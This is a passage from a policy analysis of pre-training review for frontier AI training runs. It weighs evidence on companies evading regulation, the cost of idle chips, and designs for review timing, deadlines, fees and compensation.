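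*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that many of the firms at 49 employees had not stopped growing. The tax records used headcounts reported by the companies themselves. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated firm size from social security records, which list every employee, the pile-up disappeared. Well below the threshold, about half of firms reported fewer employees than the social security records showed, perhaps by mistake. Around 50 employees, the share rose to about 70 percent.

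Firms took almost no risk in reporting a false number of employees, because the tax office generally did not use it to calculate tax. Reporting a number below 50 helped them escape the law. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the reported number reached 50, but did not jump when the recalculated number did.

The two teams disagree about how much growth France lost. Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and found similar costs, which they explained by there being fewer firms at every size above 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues saw no clear drop in their own reconstruction, and their comparisons of firms on either side of the threshold suggested that it had little effect on growth.

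The second study is more useful for AI policy. Some of what looked like lawful adjustment was false reporting, which was common because nobody checked. If the chance of detection is close to zero, avoiding review is worthwhile however short the hold is. A pre-training review that relied on developers to report their own operation counts would have the same weakness.

### Mergers that no longer needed notice

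US merger law gives better evidence about detection, because Congress made detection less likely without changing what was illegal. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the government and wait 10 to 30 days before closing. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from about $10 million to $50 million. Companies no longer had to report mergers between those two sizes, but the mergers were still illegal if they harmed competition.

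*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examined more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years, a period in which some smaller mergers became exempt from reporting. After the change, investigations of newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero. In that group, mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm competition, rose sharply relative to other mergers. There was no such relative rise among larger mergers, which companies still had to report.

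Companies may also have become more secretive. Announcing the terms of an exempt deal can draw the attention of officials who would otherwise have missed it. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that by 2011 the number of deals with unpublished prices had risen by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices. The two numbers had moved closely together before 2001.

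Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold had led to more mergers but not that these had done harm. The study treated companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and such codes are often far broader than a real market. The government also blocked few mergers in either period, an average of 13 a year before the change and nine after it. Stapp suggested that companies might simply have been responding to lower regulatory costs. That explains only part of the pattern, because almost all of the increase was in mergers between competitors, even though mergers between non-competitors also became cheaper.

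Wollmann's later research resolves some of the doubts about harm by studying dialysis clinics, where markets are local and patient survival measures quality. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* summarizes the results for about 4,000 changes of ownership from 1996 to 2017, roughly half of them exempt. Exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86 percent.

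If the chance of detecting a developer that avoided pre-training review fell by that much, from 50 percent to 5 percent, the fine needed to deter it from avoiding a 90-day idle hold would rise from $1.02 billion to $10.2 billion.

Neither the French nor the American studies measure how companies respond to delay itself. The French duties did not require companies to wait for permission, and a merging company that avoided notification saved at most a few weeks in a routine case. Merging competitors probably cared more about the risk that officials would block the deal. A pre-training review that could end in refusal would give developers the same reason to avoid it, so making the review faster would remove only part of their incentive.

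### xAI's gas turbines

In the closest case from AI infrastructure, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power its data centers in Memphis before it had air permits for them. It began running turbines at the first site, Colossus 1, in 2024, and the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, says xAI installed and ran at least 35 at "the Colossus site" without the necessary permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

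For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt from permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines between August and December without permits, and by April 2026 there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

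The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce pollution rules. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The lawsuit did not stop the expansion. In a June filing, the NAACP said the number of unpermitted turbines had reached 57 by mid-May, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, a news report.

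In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened a data center whose Grok systems the military needed. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency then backed the request, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* describes the government's constitutional argument that enforcement decisions belong to the executive branch.

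Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to end the case. On 19 October she let the government join but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's request for dismissal, finding that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. The case can now go ahead, but she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

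The possible penalties are small compared with the value of the electricity. At the rate Microsoft pays IREN, the lowest in the comparison of large sites, 495 megawatts of computing brings in about $13 million a day. The maximum daily penalty for one violation is less than 1 percent of that. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, about a quarter of the revenue. So if xAI had no other source of power, running the turbines without permits would have been profitable even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. An order to switch them off would be a much stronger deterrent.

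This does not show that xAI made such a calculation. A regulator had assured xAI that it did not need permits, and xAI says it relied on that assurance. It also did not hide the turbines from the state. The dispute is over whether an exemption applied, and a company can argue about that openly while it continues working.

A developer could respond to a pre-training review in the same way, by claiming that its run fell outside the rules. Its risk would then depend on how likely it was that a court would reject that claim in time to matter. The first Southaven turbines arrived in August 2025, and 14 months later no court had decided whether they were legal. A developer could complete four 90-day training runs in that time.

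### Why large developers have less room

Training a frontier model in secret would be much harder than misreporting the size of a small French firm. Few clusters are large enough to do it, and they are conspicuous enough for Epoch AI to rank the largest. Even the reference cluster needs a large power supply and cooling equipment. Outsiders can sometimes see when equipment is running. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage from the news outlet Floodlight that shows the Southaven turbines operating nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines needed permits.

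Officials who can see a data center would still need records or access to learn what its chips are computing. But many people know about a large run, including the developer's engineers and often the staff of the cloud company that owns the chips. Many AI employees have publicly supported tools for slowing development, so a developer could not count on all its staff to keep quiet about an illegal run.

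A publicly traded developer also risks a fall in its share price. If news of a violation cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 4 percent, or $40 billion, a 1.3 percent chance of discovery would make the expected loss larger than the $508 million cost of the hold. A much smaller loss could still deter a violation.

Government contracts have a less certain effect. Federal agencies can bar a company from new contracts for misconduct, which would be a serious threat to a developer that sells a lot to the government. But the government can also depend on the developer. In the xAI case, it defended the company partly because the military was using its model. A developer that officials cannot easily replace may reasonably expect lenient treatment.

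The temptation to avoid review is therefore likely to be greatest for a company with one cluster, no other work to run on it and few assets that a court could seize. It bears the full cost of a hold, and a $1 billion fine is no worse for it than any other fine that would bankrupt it. It would also have the strongest reason to move its next project to a country without a review, where neither it nor its foreign rivals would have to wait.

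Nobody has yet observed how developers behave under mandatory pre-training review, so it is unknown how likely they would expect detection to be or how many would look for a way around the rules. Existing compute thresholds, such as the EU's, are a poor guide because developers who cross them face extra paperwork but don't have to leave chips idle while they wait for permission.

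## How could a review leave fewer chips idle?

Few chips need to stand idle if officials review a training run while the cluster is being built or is busy with an earlier run, but officials then know less about the run they are approving. If a hold is unavoidable, letting the chips do other work cuts the cost of 30 days from $169 million to about $34 million. If the possible harm is $100 billion, the expected benefit of a 30-day idle hold exceeds its cost when the hold lowers the probability of that harm by more than 0.17 percentage points.

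### Five designs compared

A good review process leaves chips idle for few days, puts little pressure on the reviewer to approve, and gives developers little to gain by avoiding review. These usually go together, because the daily loss from idle chips creates the pressure and gives developers a reason to avoid review. The table assumes officials need 30 days to study a new plan, or seven days to check a run by a developer they have already approved.

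| Design | Idle days | Pressure on the reviewer | Chip time saved by avoiding review | What the reviewer does not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review once the cluster is ready | 30 | High from the first day | $169 million | What the model will be able to do |
| Review during construction | None if officials finish on time | Low until the chips arrive | None if officials finish on time | The final methods and data as well |
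| Approval of the developer, then a short check | 7 per run | Moderate | $39 million | The developer's later plans, when it wins approval |
| Immediate start, with four one-day stops | 4 | Rises as the developer spends more | $23 million | What the rest of the training will add |
| Hold, with other work allowed | Few | Lower, at $1.13 million a day | $34 million | Whether the other work is part of the held run |

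### Reviewing before the chips are ready

A developer could submit its training plan when it orders the chips. If officials finish before the cluster is running, the review leaves no chips idle. For later runs on the same cluster, the developer could apply while the previous run is still going. An application on day 60 of a 90-day run would give officials their 30 days. But they would have to decide without final test results from the model still in training, which would be some of the best evidence about its successor.

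An early reviewer has to rely on forecasts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that governments can prepare for a model before it exists because researchers can roughly predict its capability from the resources that go into it. The paper doubted that this would last, because developers seemed to be gaining less from larger runs. That doubt looks premature now, but developers have also found other ways to make models more capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved through extra training after the main run and by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

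Training methods also improve during construction. If officials approve a limit of 10^26 operations a year before training starts, and efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the developer could train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations at the time of approval. Officials would have to account for that, and check just before the run starts that the plan has not changed in some other important way.

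The timing affects refusals too. A developer that hears of serious doubts a year before a training run can cancel part of its chip order or plan another use for the cluster. If officials raise the same doubts in the last week before the run, the developer already has $4 billion of chips that it isn't allowed to use for their main purpose, and it will push much harder for approval.

### Special compute zones

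Developers often wait longer for electricity and building permits than a training review would take. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2025 that the government create "special compute zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, partly by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, and by creating new exclusions from environmental review under NEPA. In return, developers would have to protect their models from the most capable foreign hackers. IFP argues that companies neglect this kind of security because any company that pays for it alone falls behind its competitors.

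A review of training runs would fit IFP's bargain, although IFP did not propose one. Officials who were already inspecting a site's security could study the first training plan during construction, and the developer would get its power sooner in exchange. A late review that left a 5-gigawatt site idle would cost $201 million a day, or $6 billion over 30 days, at the reference cluster's rent and power use.

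Some measures that would speed up reviews would also harm other people. IFP suggests using secrecy rules to withhold details of environmental reviews, which it says would limit opponents' ability to sue. Residents near a site like xAI's in Southaven could then lose much of their influence. Parts of the plan also relied on NEPA regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025.

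### Approving the developer

NEPA lets agencies avoid studying the same questions again for every project. An agency can examine a whole program once, in a programmatic review, and then write shorter reviews of the individual projects, which is called tiering. A law firm's 2024 article on JD Supra describes efforts to encourage programmatic reviews and tiering. Under the 2023 amendments, an agency can rely on a programmatic review for five years before re-evaluating its analysis, unless there are substantial new circumstances. Five years would be far too long for AI, because at the current pace METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

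Suppose officials approved a developer for a year and then took seven days to check each run. With three runs a year, the reference cluster would stand idle for 21 days, at a cost of $118 million. Three full reviews would leave it idle for 90 days, at a cost of $508 million.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign investments for security risks, is testing something similar. Since May 2025, it has asked some of its most frequent applicants to fill in a detailed questionnaire before they have a deal to submit. It hopes this will speed up later reviews, though the legal process stays the same. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a case in which a friendly country of origin was not enough to make a deal safe. CFIUS raised concerns about one German company's plan to buy another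 because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had operations in the United States. Similarly, a developer with a good record could plan a run with risks that its earlier runs never posed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of training runs. A developer would be covered if it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Officials would examine its work as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way.

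Ball and Ramakrishnan argue partly that operations are hard to count. A law based on the size of a run has to specify whether to count failed experiments, restarts after a fault, and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Any choice gives developers a way to stay just below the limit. Brundage also argues, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, that rules aimed only at models and systems miss much of what matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies would have to do, so their proposal could be much milder than a pre-training review or just as strict.

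*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes more specific oversight for developers that have started a run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A permanent team would examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and officials would test models at critical points in their development. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research.

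Under ARI's plan, a developer would not routinely need permission to train. Officials could halt development in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Idling the reference cluster for three days would cost $17 million.

California's 2025 law is a lighter form of company oversight. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law empowers officials to check companies' claims about their safety practices. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

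Overseeing companies leaves few chips idle, so developers have little reason to avoid this kind of oversight. But a dangerous run could start before examiners notice or understand it, and examiners who spend years with one company may come to share its views. A spending threshold could also lead developers to stay just below it, as some French firms did to avoid rules that apply at 50 employees. That is a smaller problem here, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and most of them spend far more than any likely threshold.

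### Keeping the chips busy

Officials could let a run start at once and pause it at set points to test the model. Four one-day stops in a 90-day run would cost $23 million. If officials ended the run at the halfway point, the developer would have wasted $254 million of chip time. On average, this approach would cost less than a 30-day idle hold as long as officials ended fewer than about 60 percent of runs at the halfway point.

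The testers could examine a real but unfinished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties would probably emerge during training, when they are also hardest to assess. Once training has begun, a thief could steal a checkpoint, so this design gives up some of the protection of a pre-training review. The reviewer would also face more pressure at each successive stop, because the developer would have more to lose.

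Drug regulators sometimes let part of a study begin while they consider the rest, which UNC's guide for researchers, *IND Application Process*, calls a partial hold. Officials reviewing an AI training run could similarly let the developer perform the first 10^26 operations while they decide whether to allow the rest. That would keep the reference cluster busy for 29 days of a 30-day review. It would be reasonable only if officials were confident that a model trained with that much compute was safe.

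If the run has to wait, officials can still let the developer use the chips for other work, but they would not know whether its experiments were preparation for the held run. For example, the developer could use the hold to generate training data for that run. Officials could allow such work but require records of what each group of chips was doing.

### Clocks and default rules

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval would expose the public to the risk of an unexamined run, while continuing to block the run would cost the developer up to $5.64 million a day.

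American drug trials use the first rule. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application, or sooner if the agency agrees. The agency can stop a trial from starting by issuing a clinical hold. It usually sends no letter of approval, so a trial can begin even if reviewers miss a danger or run out of time, and the participants bear that risk.

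FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* acknowledges that this gives reviewers little time and says the agency designed its clinical hold procedure accordingly. One commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, by which time the trial could have been well under way. After a company fully answers the objections, the agency has 30 days to reply, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999). An application put on hold can therefore take 60 days plus the time the company needs to prepare its answer.

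Merger review has a longer second stage for difficult cases. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* explains that companies usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government. If officials want more information, they send a "second request" and get another 30 days once both companies have substantially complied. The companies may then merge unless the government acts to stop them. Officials can also end the wait early for deals that raise no concerns. The American Action Forum notes that this practice resumed in February 2025.

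In the 2025 fiscal year, officials sent second requests for 41 of 1,944 eligible deals, or 2.1 percent. Those cases take much longer than two 30-day periods, because the second period doesn't start until the companies hand over what officials asked for. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of publicly disclosed cases, found that they took an average of 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025.

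If 2.1 percent of AI applications took 9.1 months and the rest took 30 days, the average wait would be only 35 days. But there are few frontier runs, and most are unusual in some way. If half of them went to a second stage, the average would be 153 days, which would cost the reference cluster $865 million.

CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment in the United States, has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for a second-stage investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide. In 2025, CFIUS investigated 114 of 207 cases, or 55 percent. Companies withdrew 61 applications and later resubmitted 51, which restarted the review period. In most cases they withdrew after learning that the deal posed a security risk, because they wanted more time to consider the government's conditions. Clifford Chance's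 *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the share withdrawn and refiled at 25 percent, up from 18 percent in 2023.

An AI developer could face the same choice near a deadline. If officials say they will refuse unless the developer changes its plan, the developer is better off asking for more time, even with idle chips costing $5.64 million a day. So a strict deadline limits the agency's time but does not guarantee a final answer.

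CFIUS also pauses its review deadlines when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total, and the official review times exclude those days. An idle reference cluster would have lost $677 million in rent over 120 days.

The table applies the official limits and actual durations to the reference cluster, assuming that the chips stand idle throughout.

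| Procedure | Length | Lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial, standard wait | 30 days | $169 million |
| Foreign investment, first review (median) | 45 days | $254 million |
| Foreign investment, with investigation (median, excluding paused days) | 91 days | $513 million |
| Merger with a second request (average, first half of 2026) | 9.1 months | $1.56 billion |

Companies can complete many foreign investments without waiting for CFIUS, because notifying it is often voluntary. But the government may later order them to undo the deal. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call in a deal for review never expires. Clearance normally protects a company from another review.

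A similar rule for AI would let a developer start at its own risk. If officials later made it delete the model, it would lose the 90 days of chip time spent on the run, worth $508 million. Waiting 30 days with idle chips costs a third of that, so a developer that cared only about chip time would start if it thought the chance of deletion was below one in three. A chance close to one in three might be far too high for the public, since the model could do harm before anyone deleted it.

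The best default when a review runs late depends on how much longer it is likely to take. Suppose a run has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and a full review would prevent a fifth of the expected loss, or $200 million, which equals about 35 days of lost rent. It would be better to keep the run blocked if officials needed one more week, but to let it start, preferably with stops for testing, if they might need another six months. A law could therefore allow one short extension, during which the run stayed blocked, and then require officials either to refuse with reasons or to let the run begin under conditions.

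It would also need to limit the time before the review period begins, as the law on foreign investment does. CFIUS took an average of 3.4 business days to accept a formal application in 2025, against a limit of ten.

A predictable end date helps even developers that never face a hold. IFP argues that investors in energy projects demand higher returns when they cannot predict regulatory delays. If an open-ended review raised the interest rate on the reference cluster from 9 to 15 percent, the extra interest would total $720 million over three years, more than the rent lost in four 30-day holds.

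### Fees and compensation

Application fees could pay for faster reviews. Employing 200 specialists at an assumed $250,000 each would cost an agency $50 million a year. With 20 applications a year, the fee for each would be $2.5 million, less than half a day's rent on the reference cluster. Reviews could continue during a funding lapse if Congress let the agency keep spending the fees.

A project's sponsor can ask to pay for a shorter NEPA deadline, and the government must name the fee within 15 days of receiving the required information, according to CEQ's *Section 112 of NEPA*. The law firm Allen Matkins says a sponsor that writes its own review pays 125 percent of what the agency expects to spend supervising it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tax Law's Permit Fee Seen as Speeding Environment Reviews* (2025) reported that former officials were unsure whether the system would work as intended, and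 predicted that wealthy developers would benefit most.

Selling faster reviews would be a particular problem in AI, because a rich developer could use the extra speed to overtake a rival. A start-up with one cluster would benefit most from a quick answer but could least afford to pay for it. Charging every applicant on the same scale would be fairer. Applicants should also owe the fee whether officials approve or refuse the run, so that the agency does not earn more by approving.

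The government could also compensate developers when a review runs late. Under NEPA, a court can set a schedule for an agency that misses a deadline, but the applicant still bears the cost of waiting. If an AI agency had to pay the full rent on the idle chips, it would owe $169 million for a 30-day overrun, more than three times the annual cost of its 200 specialists. Congress would then have a strong financial reason to fund enough reviewers.

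Full compensation would leave the developer with no reason to find other work for the chips. A fixed payment of $1.13 million a day would avoid this, because the developer could keep whatever the chips earned. It would cost the government $34 million for a 30-day overrun. The money should come from the general budget, since reviewers would be under even more pressure to approve if their own agency paid for delays. Compensation moves the loss from the developer to taxpayers without reducing it, but it gives the developer less reason to avoid review or lobby for a quick approval.

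### How much harm must a review prevent?

A hold pays for itself if

reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the hold

A 30-day idle hold would cost $169 million. To break even against a possible harm of $100 billion, it would need to reduce the probability of that harm by 0.17 percentage points ($169 million ÷ $100 billion), or about one chance in 590. A two-year hold would cost $4.12 billion and need a reduction of 4.1 points.

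| Length of hold | Reduction needed if the chips are idle | Reduction needed if other work earns 80 percent of the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.17 points | 0.03 points |
| 90 days | 0.51 points | 0.10 points |
| Two years | 4.1 points | 0.82 points |

A review can reduce the probability of harm by at most the run's chance of doing harm multiplied by the share of dangerous runs that the application could reveal. If the chance of harm is 1 percent and the application could reveal a fifth of dangerous runs, the maximum reduction is 0.2 percentage points. That could just justify the cost of a 30-day idle hold, but not that of a two-year hold, even if the chips earned 80 percent of their rent from other work.

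A hold that breaks even may still be too long, because officials learn most of what they can from a plan in the first days. If, as before, they find a tenth of the remaining detectable danger each day, a 30-day idle hold in this example brings a net gain of $22 million, and a 13-day hold brings $76 million.

These figures cover only chip time. A 30-day delay might also cost Anthropic $300 million in profit, and including that loss would raise its own break-even reduction from 0.17 to 0.47 points. Society would lose less than $300 million if customers could buy a similar model from a rival.

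The postponed benefits could easily exceed the rent on the chips, though nobody can know what a month of using a model would be worth before it is built. Each $1 billion of benefits lost to the delay raises the break-even reduction by one percentage point.

Some harms, such as the deaths of millions of people or a permanent loss of political freedom, have no agreed price. If someone valued such a harm at $10 trillion, a 30-day idle hold would be worth its cost if it prevented the harm in one case out of 59,000. No reviewer could measure a change in probability that small, so for the worst harms the decision depends much more on judgment about the danger than on the cost of the chips.
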